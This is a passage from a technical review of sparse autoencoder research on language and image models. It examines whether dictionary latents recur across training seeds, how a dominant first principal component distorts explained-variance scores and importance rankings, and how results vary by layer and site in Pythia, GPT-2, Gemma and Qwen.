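It then refits the nonzero activations without the L1 penalty to remove the shrinkage, and uses the result to update the dictionary. An extra loss term pushes apart very similar directions that fire on the same input.

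Choi and colleagues trained three seeds per setting on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m and two image models. Averaged across these models, ConSDL's dictionaries had a mean cosine of 0.84 between seeds, compared with about 0.71 for the average of six SAE designs. The correlation between matched activations was 0.78, compared with about 0.57 for the SAE average. ConSDL's advantage over the best SAE design on each measure was much smaller, at 1.9 percent for the cosine and 13.3 percent for the activation correlation.

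On Pythia-160m, they removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These dictionaries have 12,288 latents and an L0 of roughly 110 to 130:

| Version | EV | Mean cosine between seeds | Dead latents | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding only | 69% | 0.29 | 9,767 | 2,144 |
| With refitting | 92% | 0.84 | 0 | 3,191 |
| With the similarity penalty | 72% | 0.30 | 8,652 | 239 |
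| With both | 93% | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the encoder isn't enough by itself. Without refitting, the L1 penalty had to be two to three times as strong to reach a similar L0, most latents died, and few latents recurred across seeds.

The version with only refitting has the highest mean cosine, but over 3,000 of its directions are near-duplicates. Duplicates can inflate the score even under one-to-one matching if both runs contain the same ones, because each copy in one run can match a different copy in the other. When Choi and colleagues removed duplicates, that version's score fell, while the full method's stayed high. A score for agreement between seeds should therefore come with a count of duplicates.

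Greater consistency didn't make individual latents better at classification. On 113 yes-or-no tasks with Pythia-160m, probes using five latents scored 0.78 for ConSDL and 0.80 for TopK, where 0.5 is chance. ConSDL also takes more computation because it solves an optimisation problem for every activation vector.

The artificial data still give some reason to care about consistency. Across 16 settings and all the methods, agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the dictionaries matched the true directions. Choi and colleagues point out that agreement alone doesn't prove recovery. Two runs can make the same mistake, such as merging two features that nearly always occur together.

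### Starting weights and data order

Paulo and Belrose, Lim and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues all changed the starting weights between runs but kept the data in the same order, so their results measure only the effect of the starting weights. Lim and colleagues say that using the same order probably makes their runs easier to match. Two independent teams would normally use different starting weights and different data orders, so they should expect to share fewer latents than these studies report.

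Starting from the same weights can also make dictionaries look more alike. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed. They think this probably helped another team match Gemma Scope latents between neighbouring layers.

Li's runs allow a more direct comparison, because two of the eight started from the same weights but were trained on the data in different orders. Li measured how well one run's attribution graph could be rebuilt from another's. An attribution graph is a matrix that predicts how changing each latent at layer 3 would change each latent's score at layer 4. To translate the graph, Li wrote every encoder row and decoder direction of one run as a combination of a few from the other.

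Between runs with different starting weights, the translation recovered 85 percent of the graph's squared size on the latents active at a given token when it used all of the other run's latents. When Li allowed only the latents active in the other run at the same token, this fell 38 percentage points to 47 percent. For the two runs that differed only in data order, the drop was 34 points.

By this measure, changing the data order changes which latents fire almost as much as changing the starting weights does. Most of the drop came from latents that narrowly missed being selected. Adding back the 10 percent of inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73 percent of the drop between runs with different starting weights and 76 percent of the drop between runs with different data orders. Adding back a random 10 percent recovered 11 percent.

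This is limited evidence about the dictionaries themselves, because the drop measures disagreement over which latents are active at a token, and two runs with very similar directions could still disagree about that. Also, only one pair of runs had different data orders, compared with 15 pairs that had different starting weights, so the gap between 34 and 38 points may be due to chance.

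## Analyses of the latents that do not recur

In Paulo and Belrose's nine runs on Pythia-160m, about 35 percent of an average run's latents had no match in any other run. These latents may be noise, meaning that their directions never converged during training. They may also be alternative descriptions, if several sets of directions reconstruct the same activations equally well and each run learns a different set. Or they may result from a training objective that leaves open a choice another objective would settle. The last two explanations overlap, because the seed can only determine which of two descriptions a run learns if both score about equally on the objective.

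### How much they contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from their SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small and measured the damage. They compared stable latents, which had a match in at least 91 of 95 other runs, with unstable ones, which had a match in at most four. Unstable latents fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44 percent, so removing equal numbers would make the unstable ones look unimportant partly because they fire less often. They therefore removed four unstable latents for every stable one, chose them at random, and repeated each draw ten times.

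Four average unstable latents together fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent, so comparing four unstable latents with each stable one more than makes up for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable latents still lowered EV only slightly, while removing far fewer stable ones lowered it much more. Splicing the reduced reconstructions into GPT-2 produced the same pattern in its prediction loss. Stable latents also reach very large activations more often, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

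A small contribution doesn't make a latent noise. When a language model wrote explanations for both groups, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of those for unstable latents and 11.3 percent of those for stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4.1 and 32.0 percent. A typical unstable latent fires on words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one on "no longer" and similar negations. GPT-5 sorted 100 explanations into the two groups with 88 percent accuracy without seeing anything else about the latents. Unstable latents therefore have something in common, and it is mostly spelling. (A language model may also fall back on spelling when a latent's examples share nothing else. The keyword counts leave out the worst explanations, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.)

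Paulo and Belrose found unmatched latents on Pythia-160m that were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that explanation predicted where the latent fired with 86.5 percent accuracy. The latent's cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose such examples because they had good explanations, so the examples show that these latents exist but not how common they are. On average, latents found in more runs had better explanations.

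Rarity also doesn't fully explain why some latents don't recur. On Pythia-160m, the rarest latents usually had no counterpart, and the most frequent ones usually had one in every run. But many unmatched latents fired more often than the average latent that recurred in every run.

The SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues built from pooled directions give mixed evidence. After brief training, one that started from the least recurrent directions explained less variance than one that started from random directions, which seems to favour the noise explanation. However, when they trained an SAE that started from the most recurrent directions, some of its latents moved to less recurrent directions. The training loss only rewards better reconstruction, so at least some of the less recurrent directions are useful.

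In their control on an untrained GPT-2, few latents recurred. The SAEs had the same design and objective as those on the trained model, so the objective alone can't make latents recur, and the structure that does must come from the trained model. A latent's failure to recur doesn't mean the activations lack structure, because a random network's activations have structure too, and few latents recur on them.

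### How a subspace can recur when its directions do not

Suppose that part of the activations varies evenly in every direction within a plane. Latent activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point. Run A learns directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and run B learns directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The cosines between them are:

| | B1 (60°) | B2 (180°) | B3 (300°) |
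|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (0°) | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| A2 (120°) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A3 (240°) | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both runs can rebuild every point in the plane exactly with at most two active latents. For the point (1, 0), run A uses A1 with an activation of 1, while run B uses B1 and B3, each with an activation of 1, and their vertical parts cancel. For a point at 60 degrees, run B needs one latent and run A needs two. Neither set is better overall, so which one a run learns depends on the seed. No latent from run A has a cosine of 0.7 or more with any latent from run B, so by the usual rule the runs share no latents, even though both sets span the same plane.

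Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents on GPT-2 arise this way, in a space with far more than two dimensions. They took equal numbers of stable and unstable latents and computed the effective rank of each group's decoder directions. It was 59 to 65 percent of the 768 dimensions for the unstable latents and about 80 percent for the stable ones. The main directions of the unstable group in one run also described the unstable groups in other runs well.

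This overlap is weak evidence, because a random subspace with 59 percent of the 768 dimensions, or about 450, would already contain 59 percent of the squared length of an average direction. The team found better evidence by training a classifier to identify one run's unstable latents from their decoder directions alone. It did almost as well on other runs, with F1 scores of about 0.7. Unstable latents must therefore lie in similar regions of activation space in different runs, which one wouldn't expect if their directions were random.

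Delisle and Tan did compare subspaces with chance for a different group of latents, those partly aligned with PC1. On Pythia-70m, the subspaces from different seeds had an overlap of 0.761, compared with 0.686 for random subspaces of the same size. An overlap of 1 means that one subspace contains the other. The excess over chance is small because the group's 318 directions span most of the 512 dimensions. On Qwen-2.5-7B, where the group spans only 141 of 3,584 dimensions, the overlap was 0.358, compared with 0.041 by chance. The evidence for a shared subspace is therefore much weaker on Pythia-70m than on the larger model.

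### A synthetic test of the subspace explanation

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this kind of ambiguity is enough to stop latents recurring. They made artificial activations, each the sum of eight features from a set of 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. TopK SAEs found the 80 unrelated features in nearly every run, but the latents for the other 20 recurred only about 25 percent of the time.

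The result broadly fits the prediction, but a free choice of directions within the plane can't fully explain it. With four evenly spaced directions in a plane, every other direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, a cosine of at least 0.71. If each run had spread 20 latents around the plane, nearly every one would have had a match. Most of the learned latents probably pointed partly out of the plane, perhaps because they mixed a feature in the plane with one outside it. This objection doesn't apply to GPT-2, because real subspaces with hundreds of dimensions have far more room for directions to differ.

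A further step of the experiment suggests that the SAEs had missed real features. The team took activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired and added that latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error, which leaves roughly the one feature the SAE had failed to identify. Clustering these vectors gave directions much closer to the true ones, although the method requires knowing how many there are. When the team put the new directions into the SAE and retrained its encoder, EV didn't improve. The data had 20 true features, so the alternative descriptions were not equally correct, but reconstruction error didn't show which was better.

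Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe a case in which there may be no single correct set of directions. Language models arrange some concepts along curves, such as the days of the week around a circle. An SAE can represent the circle with a few latents that span its plane, or with many latents that each cover one stretch of it. Another run can divide the circle at different points and reconstruct it just as well. They offer this as an explanation for why runs with different seeds disagree. One could test it directly by checking whether runs disagree more about concepts that lie on curves than about other concepts.

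Feature absorption seems a less likely cause. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption gets worse with a lower L0 and longer training, but both changes make more latents recur.

Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable latent comes from a choice of directions within a shared subspace. Such choices probably explain some unstable latents, but nobody has measured how many.

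### Rebuilding PC1 from many pairs of latents

The ambiguity can be worked out exactly for PC1. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many other sets of latents reconstruct PC1 as well as a single latent that points along it.

Let $v$ be the unit vector along PC1 and $u$ any unit vector perpendicular to it. Take two latents whose decoder directions lie at an angle $\theta$ on either side of $v$:

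$$d_+ = \cos\theta\,v + \sin\theta\,u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\,v - \sin\theta\,u$$

If the activation is $a\,v$ with $a$ positive, and both latents fire with activation $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the parts along $u$ cancel:

$$\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,d_+ + \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,d_- = a\,v$$

A second pair pointing the opposite way reconstructs negative values of $a$ in the same way. The reconstruction is exact for every angle below 90 degrees and every choice of $u$. If another run uses a different perpendicular vector $u'$, its latents have a cosine of only $\cos^2\theta$ with the first run's latents. At 60 degrees that is 0.25, so none of them match.

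These are the numbers for $a = 1{,}000$:

| Angle from PC1 | Active latents | Activation of each | Sum of activations | Squared error after removing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 million |
| 60° | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.0 million |
| 80° | 2 | 2,879 | 5,759 | 8.3 million |

A TopK SAE only limits how many latents fire, and either one or two fits easily within $k = 64$. An L1 penalty also charges for the sum of the activations, which is lowest for the aligned latent. This holds for any number of latents, not just pairs. If latents with activations $z_j$ rebuild $a\,v$ exactly, then

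$$a = \sum_j z_j\,(v\cdot d_j) \le \sum_j z_j$$

because the dot product of two unit vectors is at most 1. The two sides are equal only if every active latent points exactly along PC1.

The last column of the table shows why such latents can look very important. Removing one latent of the pair at 80 degrees leaves nothing to cancel the other's large perpendicular part, so the squared error is 8.3 million, compared with 1.0 million if both are removed. A test that removes one latent at a time would therefore rank each member of this pair far above a single aligned latent, although the pair together makes exactly the same contribution to the reconstruction.

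### The latents with the largest effects

Delisle and Tan ranked latents by such a test. They set one latent's activation to zero, kept the rest of the reconstruction, and recorded how much the language model's loss rose. They then checked how often the top 50 had a match in another run, at the usual cosine of 0.7:

| Model | PC1 share | All alive latents | Top 50 | Top 50, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
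| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-160m | 93.1% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 83.0% |
| Pythia-70m | 81.9% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |

(The last column is for SAEs trained with bypass.)

Where PC1 dominates, the latents with the largest effects recur least. This is due to a small group of latents moderately aligned with PC1, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Each of the ten dictionaries they studied has between 38 and 106 tiles, of which at most 2.6 percent recur. The parts of the PC1-aligned latents' contributions that lie outside PC1 also cancel, as the construction predicts. Their individual squared lengths add up to between 1.9 and 457 times the squared length of their sum, depending on the model, compared with about 1 for random groups of latents.

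On Pythia-70m, the top 50 recur about as often as the whole dictionary, without the reversal seen in Pythia-160m. PC1 still affects the ranking, since removing it raises the top-50 rate to 81.0 percent and hardly changes the rate for the whole dictionary. Excluding PC1-aligned latents from the ranking, which removes 3.9 percent of the alive latents, has the same effect without retraining, and 81.5 percent of the new top 50 recur. If ordinary latents near the top recur about 80 percent of the time and tiles almost never do, then roughly 20 of the original top 50 are tiles. The closeness of the two original rates, 47.5 and 47.0 percent, is therefore a coincidence that depends on the proportion of tiles in the top 50, and is not evidence that importance and recurrence are unrelated.

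The difference matters when using these latents. Delisle and Tan tried to change a model's choice between "is" and "are" by copying the activations of up to five top-50 latents from a sentence with a different subject. This worked in about 75 percent of cases on Pythia-70m, with or without the PC1-aligned latents in the ranking. On Pythia-160m it almost never worked with the original top 50, but it worked in 16 percent of cases after they excluded the aligned latents.

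The ranking also depends on how one removes a latent. Setting an activation to zero breaks the cancellation completely. Replacing it instead with a typical nonzero value for that latent, only on tokens where the latent fires, raises the top-50 rate from 5.5 to 83.0 percent on GPT-2, from 13.0 to 50.5 percent on Pythia-160m, and only from 47.5 to 51.5 percent on Pythia-70m. Leaving each passage's first token out of the loss raises the GPT-2 rate to 70.0 percent, as expected, since nearly all of GPT-2's massive activations are on that token. The finding is real, but it is specific to one very common way of measuring importance.

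### Adding an L1 penalty to TopK

If TopK's indifference to activation size causes the problem, a small L1 penalty should fix it. Delisle and Tan added one to TopK SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2, with five seeds for each penalty weight. At a weight of 0.3, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. Average L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and content FVU was practically unchanged. In ReLU SAEs, which have an L1 penalty anyway, 95 to 100 percent of the top 50 recurred in all eight models tested. (Pythia-70m was not among them.)

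This is strong evidence that the objective causes the instability at the top of the ranking. But the number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to about 1,300 per run, whereas the construction suggests that a single aligned latent would replace the tiles. Of these partly aligned latents, 72 percent recurred, up from 3 percent, and they still made up most of the top 50. A likely explanation is that the penalty differs between otherwise equal descriptions, so all the runs tend toward the same low-penalty description, whether or not it contains a perfectly aligned latent.

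The penalty had a much smaller effect on the rest of the dictionary, where recurrence rose from 45.8 to 57.3 percent. Insensitivity to activation size can therefore explain nearly all the disagreement about the top 50 but only a modest part of the disagreement overall. The penalty's weight also needs to be chosen carefully, because the same weight of 0.3 left only 53 latents alive in a separate GPT-2 experiment with somewhat different training settings.

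Delisle and Tan also tried starting one latent along PC1 and then training as usual, without a penalty. The typical number of tiles on GPT-2 fell from 65 to one, and the top-50 rate rose from 5.5 to 68 percent. But content FVU worsened from 0.149 to 0.165. They don't explain why, but the drop in alive latents from 2,864 to 2,106 may be the reason.

### Average importance and the top of the ranking

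Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents matter little, and Delisle and Tan found that the latents that matter most are unstable. Both can be true, because the first result is about averages and the second is about a few dozen latents. The share that recur changes as one moves down Delisle and Tan's ranking:

| Latents counted | Pythia-70m | Pythia-160m | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
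| Top 10 | 30.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Top 50 | 47.5% | 13.0% | 5.5% |
| Top 150 | 58.3% | 48.5% | 45.8% |
| Top 300 | 62.3% | 63.8% | 60.1% |
| All alive | 47.0% | 49.0% | 46.6% |

About 65 percent of the latents ranked 51 to 300 by importance recur on Pythia-70m, 74 percent on Pythia-160m and 71 percent on GPT-2. These rates are all well above those for the whole dictionary, so important latents below the very top do recur more often. Across all latents, importance and recurrence had a weak positive rank correlation in every model, from 0.11 to 0.19. Even on Pythia-70m, the top 10 latents recur less than the rest, although that figure is based on only ten latents compared with four other runs.

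Averaging may not be the only reason the two studies differ. A random sample of several hundred unstable latents should contain a few tiles, and removing those should do visible damage. But Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs probably had few tiles. Their EV was about 89 percent, whereas an SAE that reconstructed only PC1 would score 97 percent on Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 activations. PC1 must have held a much smaller share of the variance in Gerasimov and colleagues' data, perhaps because they normalised the activations or used longer passages. Repeating their removal test on SAEs trained on data with a dominant PC1 would show how much this difference matters.

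### Predicting stability from one run

Finding out which latents recur normally requires training more SAEs. Lim and colleagues tried to predict recurrence from a single run on layer 3 of Pythia-70m, with $k = 64$. They computed six statistics for each latent and trained a simple classifier to separate latents that matched in both other runs from those that matched in neither. They scored the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

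| Statistic | AUROC alone |
|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 |
| Contribution to reconstruction when active | 0.802 |
| Average activation when active | 0.780 |
| Length of the encoder row | 0.614 |
| Firing frequency | 0.610 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 |
| All six together | 0.869 |

Neighbour crowding is the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions recur more often than isolated ones. The second row fits the removal tests on GPT-2, presumably because latents that contribute more to reconstruction recur more. Lim and colleagues don't state the direction of this relationship, however.

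The classifier works almost equally well on another run's dictionary. On Pythia-160m it scored 0.846, compared with 0.852 for a classifier trained on that model's own latents. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing, but 0.772 once the statistics were rescaled to that model. It also transferred poorly across training lengths, scoring 0.697 when trained on SAEs after 50 million tokens and tested on SAEs after 1 billion. These scores leave out latents that matched in just one of the two other runs, which are the hardest to classify, so the method would do worse on a whole dictionary.

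Lim and colleagues had expected latents in crowded regions to recur less often than isolated ones. They thought that every run would have to find an isolated direction, whereas directions in a crowded region could rotate, as in the plane with three directions. They suggest that crowded regions hold important concepts, which many latents represent in every run, and that isolated latents may be accidents of the starting weights. Latents that have barely moved from their random starting directions would also be isolated and unmatched. That would fit the runs of 50 million tokens, in which few latents were stable yet and the same six statistics predicted stability even better, with an AUROC of 0.937. Comparing each latent's starting and final directions in a single run would test this.

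In a crowded region of the dictionary, a latent might reach a cosine of 0.7 with a nearby direction that isn't its true counterpart. The activations rule this out for most latents, because matched latents fire on the same tokens and second-best matches don't. The activations of matched latents agree most in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, where the typical correlation is 0.95, compared with 0.87 in the most isolated tenth.

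Lim and colleagues take this as evidence against the subspace explanation, since a match appears to be the same latent and not an arbitrary direction from a shared region. This is convincing for latents that have a match, but Gerasimov and colleagues proposed the subspace explanation for latents without one, which the activation test leaves out. Crowding doesn't settle the question either, because about 1,500 random directions in a 450-dimensional subspace would typically have a nearest-neighbour cosine of only about 0.15. Unstable latents can therefore share a subspace and still be isolated from one another.

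Two latents that fire on the same tokens may still affect the model differently, and Lim and colleagues didn't test whether theirs did. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) found that, in image models, removing either latent in a matched pair changed the output in nearly the same way for 12 to 70 percent of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

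## Layer-by-layer measurements

Most of the results so far come from a single layer near the middle of each model. SAEs at other layers get different scores, partly because some layers are harder to reconstruct and partly because PC1's share of the variance changes from layer to layer, which changes what EV means.

### PC1's share in Pythia-160m

Delisle and Tan measured how much variance the first two principal components hold after each layer of Pythia-160m, using 65,705 activations from 88 articles. If an SAE reconstructs PC1 almost exactly, its EV is

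$$\mathrm{EV} \approx 1-(1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

where $w_1$ is PC1's share. The last column applies this formula to an SAE with a content FVU of 0.15 at every layer:

| Layer | PC1 share | PC2 share | EV if content FVU is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8% | 4.2% | 86.5% |
| 1 | 21.0% | 4.7% | 88.2% |
| 2 | 59.4% | 2.5% | 93.9% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 0.8% | 98.9% |
| 4 | 93.3% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
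| 5 | 92.8% | 0.8% | 98.9% |
| 6 | 92.4% | 0.7% | 98.9% |
| 7 | 90.8% | 0.9% | 98.6% |
| 8 | 87.3% | 1.2% | 98.1% |
| 9 | 78.1% | 2.0% | 96.7% |
| 10 | 45.4% | 8.0% | 91.8% |
| 11 | 64.0% | 1.9% | 94.6% |

EV rises by 12.5 points between layers 0 and 4 although the SAE reconstructs everything outside PC1 equally well at both. The same EV can also hide very different errors. An EV of 97 percent implies a content FVU of about 0.03 at layer 0 and 0.45 at layer 4. (At layer 0, PC1 is a fairly ordinary direction, so an SAE may not reconstruct it exactly. If it missed 15 percent of PC1 too, its EV would be 85 percent instead of 86.5, which hardly changes the comparison.)

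PC1's share rises most at layers 2 and 3, and Delisle and Tan found that the layer 3 MLP writes strongly along PC1. When they removed the PC1 component from that MLP's output, the model's loss rose from 3.98 to 4.75, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Restoring the PC1 component after layer 6 lowered the loss only to 4.52, so the layers in between must depend on it.

PC1 accounts for nearly all of the problem in the middle layers, where PC2 holds less than 1 percent of the variance. In a small experiment at layer 6 with two seeds, removing PC1 raised the share of recurring latents among the top 50 from 4 to 86 percent. Removing 2 to 50 components gave 74 to 90 percent, with no consistent improvement over removing PC1 alone.

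PC1 accounts for about 93 percent of the variance at layer 4, less than half at layer 10, and 6.0 percent after the model's final normalisation, which rescales each token's activation vector.

PC1's dominance comes from the language model's training. In three untrained copies of Pythia-160m, PC1 accounted for only 3.7 to 5.0 percent of the variance at every layer. This supports the earlier objection to comparing EV between trained and untrained models. At layer 4, an EV of 95 percent would mean a content FVU of about 0.74 in the trained model and 0.05 in an untrained one.

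The pattern across layers differs between models. In Qwen3-8B, PC1 holds 99.7 percent of the variance at layer 7, 99.1 percent at layer 18 and 75.0 percent at layer 30. In Pythia-1.4b, PC1's share drops to 11 percent at the last layer, compared with 64 percent in Pythia-160m. For Pythia-70m, Delisle and Tan give only the layer 3 value of 81.9 percent, so one can't correct EVs at its other layers in the same way.

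Public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B show how much PC1 can affect a comparison of layers. These three come from the Gemma Scope collection, have about 16,000 latents each, and use similar numbers of active latents:

| Layer | L0 | EV | EV outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 38.3 | 77.5% | 76.2% |
| 12 | 42.0 | 75.5% | 69.5% |
| 22 | 38.4 | 71.0% | 69.9% |

The layer 12 SAE explains 4.5 percentage points more variance than the layer 22 SAE. Outside the first principal component, it explains slightly less of the variance, even though it uses more latents per token.

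### Early SAEs for every layer of Pythia-70m

A public collection of ReLU SAEs from early 2024 covers the embedding and every attention output, MLP output and residual stream position in Pythia-70m. It includes the layer 3 SAE that Mueller and colleagues scored. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also uses the collection and reports a dictionary size of 32,768 latents at each site.

Each SAE trained on about 2 billion tokens, with an L1 penalty and periodic resampling of dead latents. These are the results for the residual stream:

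| Layer | EV | L0 | Alive | Splice cost | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 59 | 41% | 0.24 | 97% |
| 1 | 85% | 54 | 38% | 0.45 | 95% |
| 2 | 96% | 108 | 27% | 0.55 | 94% |
| 3 | 96% | 68 | 22% | 0.58 | 95% |
| 4 | 88% | 61 | 27% | 0.48 | 95% |
| 5 | 90% | 72 | 45% | 0.55 | 92% |

Explained variance is a poor guide here to how much splicing in a reconstruction degrades the model's performance. Layers 2 and 3 have the highest explained variance, but splicing in their reconstructions degrades performance at least as much as at any other layer. This pattern would occur if the first principal component accounted for most of the variance in the activations.

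If PC1 accounted for 81.9 percent of the variance at layer 3, as in Delisle and Tan's data, this SAE's EV of 96 percent means it explained only about 78 percent of the variance outside PC1. Their layer 3 SAEs explained 88.7 percent with a similar L0 and a sixteenth as many latents. The gap in loss is even larger, since splicing in this SAE raised the loss by 0.58, compared with 0.18 for theirs. These comparisons are rough because the two evaluations used different text and the older one computed EV from the variance of the errors. But a difference this large suggests that training methods improved considerably after early 2024.

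The published window for counting a latent as alive is a batch of 512 tokens, which can't be right. The SAE for the token embeddings has an L0 of 3, so it could activate at most 1,536 different latents on 512 tokens, or 4.7 percent of its dictionary, but its reported alive share is 36 percent. The window may have been 512 passages of 128 tokens each, or 65,536 tokens. Even that is short, so many of the latents not counted as alive may activate rarely rather than never.

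*Superposition as Lossy Compression* adds up each latent's activations over 20,000 text samples and uses the entropy of the totals to estimate how many latents are in use, rather than classifying each one as alive or dead. A latent that fires once hardly changes this estimate, but it adds as much to a count of alive latents as one that fires constantly. The analysis uses three seeds, but they only shuffle the text, so agreement between them would not show whether retrained SAEs would give similar results.

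### GPT-2 small with a fixed L1 penalty

In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) trained one ReLU SAE for each of GPT-2's 12 layers. Each SAE had about 25,000 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens with the same L1 coefficient. GPT-2's loss without an SAE was about 3.3.

| Layer | EV | L0 | Alive | Loss with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
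| 0 | 99.15% | 12.2 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 98.37% | 14.7 | 83.4% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 98.07% | 18.8 | 80.0% | 3.37 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 25.8 | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 95.77% | 33.1 | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 5 | 94.90% | 43.6 | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 49.7 | 100% | 3.44 |
| 7 | 93.08% | 57.3 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 65.5 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71.1 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 53.8 | 100% | 3.52 |
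| 11 | 93.30% | 59.2 | 100% | 3.57 |

(Layer 0 here is probably the residual stream before the first layer runs, since its activations are much smaller than those at layer 1. If so, each number in this table is one higher than in the numbering used elsewhere.)

It would be easy to conclude that early layers are more prone to dead latents. However, the fixed L1 coefficient penalises activations more heavily, relative to reconstruction error, in early layers. Activations grow longer with depth, and the squared error grows faster with length than the L1 penalty does. If every activation is $c$ times as long, and the latent activations grow to match, the loss becomes

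$$\|cx-c\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\|cz\|_1 = c^2\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{c}\|z\|_1\right)$$

Making the activations four times as long therefore has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight by four. Bloom credits Georg Lang with pointing this out. This effect explains why L0 rises almost sixfold between layers 0 and 9, and it may also explain why all the latents are alive in the later layers.

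The published loss for the Pythia-70m collection uses the length of the error rather than its squared length. The error term and the sparsity penalty therefore both grow in proportion to $c$, so longer activations don't weaken the penalty relative to the error. This may be why L0 doesn't rise steadily with depth in those SAEs. Their share of alive latents also follows a different pattern, falling until layer 3 and recovering by layer 5. Together, the two sets give no reason to expect a general trend in dead latents with depth.

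The decline in EV is better evidence of differences between layers. EV falls by 7 points between layers 0 and 9 even though L0 rises, which should improve reconstruction. Activations in GPT-2's later layers are evidently harder to reconstruct in this setting, and the decline would probably be steeper at equal L0.

These SAEs aren't a fair test of ghost gradients, because a bug disabled much of the method. The code applied a ReLU before the exponential, so a dead latent with a negative score always output exactly 1, and its encoder received no gradient. Bloom later attributed the low number of dead latents in the later layers to the smaller dictionaries, which had about half as many latents as those in earlier attempts.

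### Attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream

The Pythia-70m collection also allows a comparison between sites in the same layer. An attention or MLP output is only what that part adds to the residual stream, whereas the residual stream contains everything the earlier layers have written. These are the results for the two outputs:

| Layer | Attention EV | Attention L0 | Attention alive | MLP EV | MLP L0 | MLP alive |
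|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 128 | 17% | 97% | 5 | 40% |
| 1 | 87% | 127 | 17% | 85% | 69 | 44% |
| 2 | 90% | 215 | 12% | 99% | 88 | 31% |
| 3 | 89% | 169 | 13% | 88% | 160 | 25% |
| 4 | 83% | 132 | 14% | 92% | 100 | 29% |
| 5 | 89% | 144 | 20% | 96% | 102 | 35% |

At every layer, the attention SAE has the highest L0 of the three sites and the lowest share of alive latents. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that attention outputs have a low effective rank and that SAEs trained on them have many dead latents. The alive latents also fire often. At layer 2, the average one fires on about 5.5 percent of tokens, compared with 1.2 percent for the residual stream SAE.

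The SAE on the first MLP's output needs only 5 active latents per token because that output depends only on the current token. Pythia's MLPs run in parallel with attention, so the first one receives only the token's embedding, which contains no position information. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the SAE has only about 50,000 different vectors to reconstruct.

The SAE on the layer 2 MLP has the highest EV of any site (99 percent) but recovers the least loss (88 percent). EV in the residual stream also jumps at layer 2, from 85 to 96 percent. A possible explanation is that this MLP writes Pythia-70m's massive activations, as the layer 3 MLP seems to do in Pythia-160m. The higher L0 at layer 2 must account for some of the jump, so this explanation is a guess until someone measures PC1's share at layers 1 and 2.

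Loss recovered is misleading when comparing sites because it is measured relative to the loss increase from replacing a site's activations with zeros, which varies widely between sites. At layer 3, zeroing the attention output raises the loss by only about 0.4, while zeroing the residual stream raises it by about 12. Loss recovered is similar for the two, at 93 and 95 percent, but splicing in the autoencoder's reconstruction raises the loss by 0.03 for the attention output and 0.58 for the residual stream. Across all layers, the increase from splicing ranges from 0.01 to 0.05 for attention outputs, 0.06 to 0.15 for MLP outputs and 0.24 to 0.58 for the residual stream.

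The choice of site also complicates comparisons between seed studies. Paulo and Belrose found that 42 percent of latents were shared in dictionaries trained on an MLP output of Pythia-160m, whereas Lim and colleagues found that 67.2 percent were stable in dictionaries trained on the residual stream. They also used different matching rules and dictionary sizes, so the difference doesn't show that MLP dictionaries are less stable.

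### Stability by depth

Gerasimov and colleagues measured stability at three layers of three models, using TopK SAEs on the residual stream. As before, a stable latent recurs in at least 95 percent of the other runs and an unstable one in at most 5 percent.

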